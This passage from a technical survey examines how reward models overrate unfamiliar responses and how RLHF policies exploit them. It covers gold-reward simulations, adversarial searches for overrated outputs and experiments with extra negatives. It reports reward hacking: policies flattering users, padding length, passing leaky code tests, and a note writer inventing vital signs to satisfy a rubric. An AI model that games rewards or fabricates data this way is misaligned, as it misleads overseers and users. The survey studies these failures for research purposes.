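A change of corpus did more damage:

| Trained on | Tested on books | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

An energy function trained on news was right only 60.6% of the time on books, 31 points below one trained on books. Training on all three corpora restored the accuracy, but then none of the test corpora were out-of-distribution. Training on two corpora improved accuracy on the third by between 0 and 2.8 points over training on the better of the two alone, although Bakhtin and colleagues say that it helped a lot.

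These tests replaced both the human text and the generated text, so they don't isolate the effect of new negatives. Some of the loss may come from human text that differed from the training data.

The hardest test used GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI had trained on web pages. The table compares energy functions trained on output from the tested model, on output from only the smallest GPT-2, or on neither GPT-2 output nor GPT-2's training text. "Top-k" sampling draws each token from only the k most likely tokens, and "ordinary" sampling draws from all possible tokens.

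| Tested on | Same model | Smallest GPT-2 only | No GPT-2 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium GPT-2, top-k | 98.1% | 97.4% | 88.2% |
| Medium GPT-2, ordinary | 99.4% | 97.4% | 55.1% |
| Largest GPT-2, top-k | 95.0% | 90.2% | 79.2% |
| Largest GPT-2, ordinary | 99.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |

Negatives from a small model transferred well to larger models of the same family. When the training negatives included no GPT-2 text, accuracy fell by up to 44 points, and the generator's sampling method mattered more than its size. The energy function may have learned features specific to one sampling method, but published accounts differ on which method produced the training negatives. The 2019 paper describes top-k sampling with k = 10, while *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reports the same accuracies but describes ordinary sampling.

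The largest generator here had 1.5 billion parameters, so the accuracies themselves say little about current language models.

### Random text with lower energy than real text

All these negatives were fluent text from language models. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the energy function assigned lower energy to blocks of random text than to real text. Replacing words in real passages, or swapping neighbouring words, also lowered the energy on average, although it made the passages less likely under the language model.

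They could also use the gradient of the energy to choose the edits. In one example, a machine-written passage about an actor had an energy of 0.77, and the real passage had 0.25. Changing five words lowered the machine-written passage's energy to 0.00, below the real passage's, although the edits turned an actor's name into "Gor Trem" and "After graduating" into "After Health".

Bakhtin and colleagues think that the energy function learned to recognize generated text rather than real text. The loss treats the two classes symmetrically, so a function can succeed by modelling either one, and machine-written text has simpler regularities. Text then gets low energy if it lacks the generator's typical marks, such as repeated phrases. Training mostly on harder negatives might not change this if they come from the same generator. Using the hardest of three negatives instead of one chosen at random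 raised accuracy on books from 82.9% to 84.6%, but this test covered only familiar text.

The low energy of nonsense did little harm in the intended use, which multiplies exp(−E) by the language model's probability. To write a passage, Bakhtin and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E). Random text almost never appears among the 10,000. Human judges preferred passages selected with the better energy functions to ordinary language-model output 56% to 60% of the time. A separate classifier, trained on other generators, labeled 31.8% of the selected passages as human-written, compared with 17.8% of the unselected ones.

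### What carries over to reward models

With energy again meaning −r, the image experiments give another reason not to judge a reward model by the policy it produces. A moderately optimized policy may write good responses because training stopped at the right point, even though further optimization of the same reward would make them worse. The mechanism in Nijkamp and colleagues' networks needs negatives from the sampler, so it can't arise when a developer trains a reward model once on fixed comparisons. It could arise if developers repeatedly collected new comparisons after a fixed amount of optimization, because the labels would correct the scores only for the kinds of responses the policy had reached.

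Bakhtin and colleagues' explanation for their results on random text also applies to some preference data. If preferred responses come from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model, a reward model can fit the comparisons by penalizing patterns typical of the weak model, and nonsense without those patterns would score well. Bakhtin and colleagues found similar results with a ranking loss, which compares real and generated text in the same context, much as the Bradley–Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

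The outcome is different if both responses come from the same model and share its habits equally. The comparisons then don't constrain the scores of responses without those habits, but we have no particular reason to expect those scores to be too high.

The analogy between energy models and reward models also fails in other ways. A density model should never assign low energy to random text, but an unfamiliar response may deserve a high reward. The accuracy tables also report how well a function identifies where a text came from, but a reward model that couldn't do this might still rank answers correctly.

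Multiplying exp(−E) by the language model's probability gives the same formula as the optimal KL-penalized policy with β = 1, so the reference policy can offer similar protection against nonsense. In the example about the actor, the five edits raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how much it surprises the language model, from 20.8 to 117.3. If these figures cover 40 generated tokens, the edited passage is about 10³⁰ times less likely than the original, while its lower energy increases its weight by a factor of only 2.2. The optimal policy would give the edited version a higher probability than the original only if β were below about 0.011. The reference policy would not protect against an overrated response that is fluent and fairly likely under that policy.

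## Measurements of reward overestimation on novel responses

To measure how much a reward model overrates a response, we need to know how good the response actually is. Having people rate responses throughout a training run is too expensive, so most studies use a second, larger reward model to score them instead. A few studies do use human ratings, or edit responses in ways that shouldn't change their ranking.

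### The gold-reward simulation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used a policy to generate pairs of responses to the same prompts and always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and tracked both its proxy and gold scores.

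Since the scores have no natural zero, Gao and colleagues shifted them so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Their paper gives an example of what best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Draws (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
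| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise as n grows, but the gold score goes up and down. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve that rises to a peak and then falls. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

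- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly speaking, α sets the early gain and β the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
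| Distance d where the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at 1, at a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 draws. It would not fall back to its starting value until a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million draws. Best-of-n therefore over-optimizes slowly, and a developer who draws 16 responses may never see over-optimization.

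Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exactly right, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, but it extrapolated better than one alternative with a finite slope. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What moves the curve

Larger proxies did better with the same policy and data. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. A larger proxy therefore delayed and softened the decline but didn't speed up the early gain.

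More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat guessing. New comparisons helped much more than repeated passes over old ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

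Policy size had little effect on overestimation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which tested only two sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. The methods look more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

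Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The reinforcement learning curve can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by βd log k than with a single proxy. This result is calculated from the formula, and Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

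### Replications with other models and labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the simulation from open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. In half of the experimental conditions, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators.

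Over-optimization appeared with and without the wrong labels, so Gao and colleagues' unrealistically clean labels don't explain it. A KL penalty of 0.2 removed the decline for single reward models but also lowered performance considerably. That would fit the comparison with early stopping if a penalty this strong stops the policy well before its peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning formula also describes methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. It measured the gold reward as the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to one from the dataset. The formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, but correcting for length in the training objective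 didn't eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### Other reasons for a falling gold score

Gao and colleagues expect that the gold score falls mainly because the policy moves out of distribution, where the proxy overrates its responses. They illustrate this with a proxy that rewards length without limit, like the one in the earlier length example. But they didn't test this explanation, and the falling gold score alone doesn't prove it.

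The measurements rule out the explanation that the proxy's errors are just independent, normally distributed noise. If they were, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the gold score, by a fraction Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the rise in the proxy score. Such noise could explain a gap between the two scores, but not a decline in the gold score.

Some kinds of error on ordinary responses can make the average true reward rise and then fall as the score threshold increases, as it does in the simulation. In Kwa and colleagues' example, the reward model makes mistakes only on responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, which are 68% of all responses. Responses that score above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, but for those that score above 3, the average is 0.34.

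The OOD explanation is even less obvious for best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on pairs of responses from the unoptimized policy, and best-of-n picks from more responses by the same policy. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an unusual proxy score, but it may not be unusual in any other way. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so it is more likely to produce kinds of responses that were not in the proxy's training data.

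The gold model can also be wrong. It is a reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons, so its scores for OOD responses are as unconstrained as the proxy's. In the riddle above, it scores the pothole higher than the sponge, which few people would do. When the two models disagree on a strange response, the proxy may have overrated it or the gold model may have underrated it. They may also make the same mistakes, which would not show up in the simulation. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not apply to human judges.

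A reward model can mislead a policy even if it ranks every pair correctly. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models score equally good responses differently, and that this can lead to bad policies. Accuracy on preference pairs doesn't reveal the problem, because each test pair has a better response and a worse one. At β = 0.1, a score difference of only 0.5 makes the optimal policy favour one of two responses by 148 to 1 when both are equally likely under the reference policy.

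### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar responses

To test whether OOD responses cause reward overestimation, we have to separate them from in-distribution responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) does this in a simulation with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller proxy models. Besides the reward, each proxy learns to predict the next token of the responses in its own training data. A response is "supported" if every token in it has a nonzero predicted probability, and "unsupported" otherwise. In practice, the paper's training method treats a probability below 0.0001 as zero.

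Dai and colleagues collected the responses that a policy generated during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. They then checked how often the proxy and the gold model gave the higher score to the same response.

| Training run | Agreement, supported responses | Agreement, unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
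| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on its test set. On unsupported responses, its accuracy was 14 points lower on average, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training.

This is good evidence that the proxy is less reliable on unfamiliar responses. It is weaker evidence of overestimation, because an agreement rate doesn't show which response the proxy wrongly preferred. Optimization raises proxy scores, so late in training the proxy probably preferred the newer response in most pairs, and most of its mistakes would then be overestimates of that response.

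Some of the 14 points may have other causes. Unsupported responses are most common late in training, when the policy has had the most time to exploit the proxy's errors. Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token had a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of 100-token responses would contain at least one, compared with 45% of 300-token responses. PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length during training, so the unsupported group probably contained more long responses, and the proxy may have scored them inaccurately because of their length.

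### A deliberate search for overrated responses

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for responses that reward models overrate. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that one reward model rates high and another rates low. They take strong disagreement as a sign that a response is OOD, and the low rating as a sign that it is bad. Neither sign is conclusive, so they had human and machine judges check the responses.

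Bukharin and colleagues applied the search to three reward models that score near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. A reward model failed a test if it gave the higher score to the response that the judge considered worse. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, judged about 50 pairs for each method and reward model. For comparison, the researchers also over-optimized a policy in the usual way, training it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

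| Reward model | Search: human judges | Search: DeepSeek-R1 | Search: Llama 405B | Ordinary over-optimization: human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human judgements show overestimation more directly than any simulation can. The exact rates are uncertain because there are so few pairs. Even 50 failures out of 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of 94%.

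The judges mostly agree, except on Llama-Nemotron 70B, where people confirmed 83% of the failures and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. To confirm a failure, a language-model judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation, which lowers its count if its verdict depends on the order. Bukharin and colleagues suspect responses that fool a reward model sometimes fool a language-model judge too. With Llama 405B as the only judge, Llama-Nemotron 70B would have looked fairly robust.

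The percentages measure how well the search works. A reward model could overrate randomly chosen unfamiliar responses far less often, and ordinary training might not find the same responses as the search. Human judges confirmed failures in only 18% to 24% of cases after ordinary over-optimization.

The difference was larger in a gold-reward simulation with a stricter test, which required a response to have an above-average proxy score and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On held-out prompts, the search's responses met both conditions every time, while the over-optimized policy's responses met them 1.3% of the time. The over-optimized policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Many badly overrated responses therefore existed, but an ordinary policy exploited few of them, at least within that amount of training.

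Each reward model overestimated a different kind of response. Skywork-Gemma 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Language models rarely write such responses, so preference datasets probably contain few of them, in which case the scores come from extrapolation.

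Responses that one reward model overrated were rarely overrated by another. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. We would expect this if the comparisons don't determine the scores of these responses, so that the scores depend on each model's architecture and training. But the search is also biased towards this result. The searches against Skywork-Gemma 27B and Nemotron 340B looked for responses that Llama-Nemotron 70B scored low, so a response that Llama-Nemotron 70B also overrated would have counted against the search policy. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses responses that every reward model overrates.

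### When disagreement reveals a bad response

Disagreement between reward models is a popular warning sign because measuring it requires no judge, and some proposed remedies penalize it during training. In their simulation, Bukharin and colleagues trained two proxies that differed only in random seed and measured the correlation between the proxies' disagreement and the gold reward. It was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 for responses from the search, so disagreement explained about 0.3% of the variation in quality in the first group and 49% in the second.

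Disagreement between the proxies therefore seems useful when it is very large and nearly useless otherwise. However, the −0.70 correlation partly reflects how the search works. All the responses it finds have a high score from the target proxy, so the proxies disagree most where the other proxy gives a low score. Because that other proxy learned from the gold model's labels, its low scores should match low gold scores to some extent. The correlation might be weaker for OOD responses that were not selected this way.

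### Edited responses and a 2026 audit

Another way to avoid needing a judge is to edit pairs with known labels. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made small changes to RewardBench examples that should preserve their meaning, or at least which response is better. All the top-ranked reward models they tested were brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reproduces the benchmark, describes large drops in accuracy even after minor edits. Some of these edits target code, mathematics and safety prompts.

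These tests show that slightly unfamiliar wording can be enough to make a reward model less accurate, even on a familiar question. As in Dai and colleagues' experiment, though, lower accuracy could mean that the model overrates the edited bad response or underrates the edited good one. Wu and colleagues also used machine-learning models for some edits, such as paraphrases, and checked by hand only on a small scale that the meaning stayed the same. Some apparent errors may therefore reflect real changes in meaning.

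Small edits are also much less effective than Adv-RM's search at finding responses that a reward model scores too highly. Bukharin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and kept the versions that raised the score most, and human judges confirmed failures in 13% to 20% of cases.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines the top of the reward scale instead. It sorts responses with a reward above 0.85 into genuine ones and ones that exploit the reward model:

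| Type of exploit | Genuine | Exploitative | Share exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Excessive length | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Gaming code rewards | 2 | 303 | 99% |

By the end of the training runs, the audit flagged 26%, 40% and 42% of the policy's output on the three tasks. A high score was thus poor evidence of quality, and for code it was almost a sign of low quality. The responses need not be OOD for this to happen. Annotators may prefer flattering or longer answers, and a reward model could learn that preference from its training comparisons. It would then overrate such answers even where it had plenty of data.

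### Over-optimization without preference pairs

If contrastive training were the cause of over-optimization, other kinds of reward should not have this problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied a reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a prompt, such as "uses clear language". A language-model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This reward has a fixed zero and is not fitted to pairs of responses.

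In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model was tested on a separate medical benchmark, and its answers were graded by both the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the gold model. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak.

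Nearly all of the training judge's errors were overestimates. It rarely rejected a criterion that the gold judge accepted, at most 3.1% of the time. Late in the medical run, however, about 40% of all criteria were accepted by the training judge but rejected by the gold judge. By then the policy's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which look organized but contain little.

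Yang and colleagues argue that a judge who was simply too strict or too lenient would shift a curve up or down, but would not make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the gold judge's errors could change as the policy changes, but the empty templates make this explanation less likely. They call their test benchmarks "out-of-distribution" because the prompts differ from those in training, which does not establish whether the responses were also of an unfamiliar kind.

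The training judge is a language model that probably went through preference training too, so the comparison is imperfect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers a case with no learned judge, in which a program earns its reward by passing a set of tests. Some test sets are leaky, meaning that they also pass wrong programs. Training on these tests added 8.37 points of reward but produced no measured change in ability on new problems. In one family of models, about half of the programs that passed only because of the leaks were wrong.

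The untrained base models had already written the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have made existing mistakes more common. This suggests that exploitation, which doesn't require a contrastive loss, also doesn't require novel responses.

Over-optimization alone is therefore not evidence against contrastive training, because any fixed, imperfect score can produce it. The pairwise loss might still make it worse. The gold-reward simulation could test this, because the gold model scores every response as well as giving a preference for every pair. Researchers could train one proxy on the pairs and another to predict the gold scores of the same responses. Neither set of labels covers responses outside the data, such as C in the earlier examples. If both proxies overrated OOD responses equally, the cause would be the limited data and the way the network extrapolates. If the pairwise proxy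 overrated them more, the loss might be the cause, but the difference could also come from the other proxy's more informative labels.

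## Experiments that change the negatives

If a reward model overrates some responses because it never saw anything like them as a negative, adding such responses to the training data should lower their scores. Researchers have tried four sources of new negatives: responses to other prompts, responses found by deliberate search, fresh samples from the current policy, and responses chosen to cover whatever an optimized policy might write. The first two need no new judgements, because the method assumes they lose. A judge evaluates the last two and may decide that they are better.

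### Responses to other prompts

In an ordinary preference dataset, both responses are on topic, so a reward model can fit many comparisons without using the prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, choosing the longer one gives 80% accuracy. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to make such shortcuts useless by mixing responses from different prompts.

They shuffle the dataset twice, so each prompt has six responses, its own two and four from two other prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs, including the original comparison. Eight of the 14 new pairs compare an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and the on-topic response counts as the winner even if annotators rejected it in the original comparison. The other six pairs contain only off-topic responses and count as ties.

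Many of these pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much, which is another instance of the density chasm. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted win probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so about 35% of the pairs they checked passed the filter. The ordinary model may have been wrong mainly on the ties, because it had not been trained to score two off-topic responses equally.

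Liu and colleagues tested whether the new pairs remove a shortcut by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. In the original pairs, the opening appears only on preferred responses, but the new pairs also include it on off-topic responses that lose, which makes it a less reliable sign of the preferred response. They then added the same opening to randomly chosen candidates and ran best-of-n. The model trained with the new pairs selected candidates with the opening less often than the ordinary model did. However, the opening was common in the training data, so the experiment tests reliance on a misleading pattern, not extrapolation to unfamiliar responses.

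The main results come from RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 51.5% | 65.6% |
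| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-8, length-controlled win rate | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best-of-64, length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Best-of-64, average length in characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |

The best-of-n rows are the most relevant to over-optimization. Increasing n from 8 to 64 added only 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model but 15.1 with the new one, so the new model's scores remained useful under stronger selection.

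Much of this improvement is related to length. Without the length correction, the best-of-64 win rates are 57.6% and 63.0%, a much smaller gap. Liu and colleagues also used DPO to train policies on labels from each reward model, and included ODIN, an earlier reward model that separates length from quality. The length-controlled win rates were 33.5% for the ordinary model, 48.3% for ODIN and 52.5% for the model with the new pairs. Correcting for length alone therefore produced about four fifths of the gain. Leaving out the ties only lowered the win rate to 51.7%, so the off-topic negatives seem to be responsible for most of the effect.

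These experiments used a pairwise ranking model, which takes both responses as input together and predicts the winner. It doesn't score each response separately, so we can't tell from the results how much the new pairs would lower a scalar reward for any particular OOD response.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* takes a related approach but creates new answers instead of reusing old ones. Its labels follow a causal graph in which the true reward depends on only some attributes of an answer.

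### Off-topic negatives in the policy's own loss

Hong and colleagues add off-topic responses to the loss that trains the policy, because DPO gives these responses log-ratio rewards only slightly below those of ordinary rejected responses. The implicit reward is therefore wrong for off-topic responses, but that doesn't mean the policy writes them. The log-ratio measures only the change from the reference policy, so a response whose probability is 10⁻⁶⁰ both before and after training has a reward of zero.

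Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with different mixes of strong negatives (responses to the same prompt) and weak negatives (responses to other prompts). One of the benchmarks, MT-Bench, consists of 160 conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

| Strong negatives | Weak negatives | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 8.2% | 6.44 |
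| 0 | 2 | 9.4% | 6.57 |
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.1% | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.6% | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 17.3% | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.0% | 7.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 21.3% | 7.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 24.0% | 7.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.5% | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.6% | 7.43 |

Training with weak negatives alone barely improved on the untrained model. A policy can satisfy that loss by staying on topic, which it could already do. Combining weak negatives with strong ones usually helped on AlpacaEval, but a ratio of six weak negatives to one strong negative did slightly worse than DPO.

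Dilution of the strong negatives by the weak ones may explain this. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio reward is zero and the softmax loss pushes all negatives down equally. With one strong and six weak negatives, the strong one gets about 14% of the downward push, whereas in DPO it is the only negative and gets all of it. With three strong and eight weak negatives, the strong ones together get about 27%.

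The best mix depends on the benchmark. Three strong and eight weak negatives gave the highest AlpacaEval score and the lowest MT-Bench score of any mix with strong negatives. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points if we treat each comparison as a win or loss. The 1.8-point advantage of one strong and two weak negatives over DPO could therefore be noise. The 7.2-point difference between zero and eight weak negatives, with three strong negatives in both cases, is probably too large to be noise.

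Hong and colleagues also tracked both methods throughout training. DPO's MT-Bench score fell rapidly after the first pass over the data, while the score with weak negatives peaked at the end of the second pass and then declined more slowly. When they varied the KL penalty, weak negatives gave higher scores at large KL divergences but made no visible difference at small ones. This fits the idea that extra negatives matter most once a policy has moved far from its reference, although the KL comparison used only 80 prompts.

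Some of the benefit may not depend on what the negatives contain. Adding a constant margin to the rejected response's reward, with no new negatives, raised DPO's AlpacaEval score to 22.3%, higher than the 19.2% for one strong and two weak negatives. With the same kind of margin, weak negatives gave 23.0%, only 0.7 points more than DPO with the margin.

Each comparison also requires the policy to process more responses. Hong and colleagues call the extra computation and memory a major handicap of their method.

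### Responses found by search

Off-topic responses are easy to find, but a reward model may not overrate them. Bukharin and colleagues tested this on 128 prompts in their gold-reward simulation. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model never preferred a response written for another prompt when the gold model disagreed. This contrasts with Hong and colleagues' result for DPO's implicit reward, and suggests that a separate reward model makes its worst errors on other kinds of responses.

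Bukharin and colleagues therefore took their negatives from the overrated responses their search policy had found. They kept a response if the target reward model scored it above the starting policy's average for that prompt and if the disagreement between the two reward models was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary responses. They paired each kept response with an ordinary response that had an above-average score, and labeled the kept response as rejected.

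They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Then they searched for weaknesses in the new model and added the responses they found to the training data. After two rounds, the search found no more weaknesses.

These pairs give a much stronger training signal than off-topic ones. If the new model scores a searched response 2 above its preferred partner, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude σ(2) = 0.88. For an off-topic response that scores 8 below its partner, the magnitude is 0.0003, as calculated earlier.

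With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a real preference dataset, policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Language models judged the outputs on 128 held-out prompts. In the gold-reward simulation, the gold score peaked only slightly higher, and the main effect was that it fell less afterwards. The added negatives seem to have steered the policy away from overrated responses without making the reward model much better at choosing among good ones.

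The change raised average accuracy on RewardBench only from 83.3% to 84.0%, with gains on hard chat questions and reasoning and small losses on chat and safety. The researchers had also used RewardBench to choose when to stop training the reward models, so it isn't a fully independent test. A developer who relied on it would have seen almost no reason to prefer the new model, even though training with that model was far more stable.

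In the simulation, using about 1,000 searched pairs gave the best final policy, and using more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the searched responses are too similar to each other, so the reward model overfits to them. This is plausible because their searches found one characteristic flaw in each of the large reward models they attacked.

The method also triples the computation, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 graphics processors. Ordinary training takes 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of search adds another 224 hours, with 192 for the search policy and 32 for a new reward model.

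Bukharin and colleagues compared their method with Liu and colleagues' off-topic pairs in the same set-up, adding two, three and five times as many off-topic pairs as there were in the original dataset. This was a strong baseline, but training stayed stable for longer with the responses found by Bukharin and colleagues' search, even though there were far fewer of them. A developer could use both, since off-topic pairs weaken shortcuts that are common in the training data and searched pairs address responses that are rare in it.

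### Fresh samples from the current policy

The preference gradient acts directly only on responses that the data collection can produce. Developers can change which responses those are by collecting new comparisons of the policy's outputs after each round of optimization and retraining the reward model. Dandapanthula and colleagues call this the usual defence against exploitation of the reward model, citing Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant and Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models. They note that every round requires a new batch of annotations and another training run.

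Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied iterated RLHF in a gold-reward simulation. Over-optimization decreased with each iteration as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvements began to level off after three iterations and over-optimization never disappeared.

The earlier estimate from Gao and colleagues' curve, a gain of βd log k from k stages, also implies diminishing returns. Three stages give a gain of 1.10βd, and a fourth adds only 0.29βd. Under this formula, the gains never stop, but each stage takes about as many resources as the last.

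Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimization. This may be because a policy carried over from the previous round keeps the tricks it learned from the previous reward model, whereas a restarted policy learns them only if the new reward model also gives them high scores.

Fresh samples from the current policy can expose the reward model to new failures, but only those the policy produces often enough to appear in the samples. They also miss responses that the reward model scores too low and the policy no longer produces.

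### Labels placed by envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiments with their envelope distribution used rewards from prompted language-model judges, not from contrastively trained reward models. The researchers used the new labels to correct the judges' instructions or scores.

In the clinical experiment, a small language model wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits. A language-model auditor scored each note for completeness, using a nine-element rubric that included vital signs. The rubric gave credit for documented vital signs without requiring them to come from the transcript. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other measurements. The auditor gave this note 18 out of 18 points.

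For each way of choosing notes, the researchers labelled eight notes and gave them to another language model, which rewrote the rubric. They then trained the policy with DPO on the new rubric's scores. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference labels and the final evaluation because a physician review of thousands of notes wasn't available. The researchers repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

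| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the base model's notes, 128 updates | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples, 128 updates | 1.0% | 0.658 |

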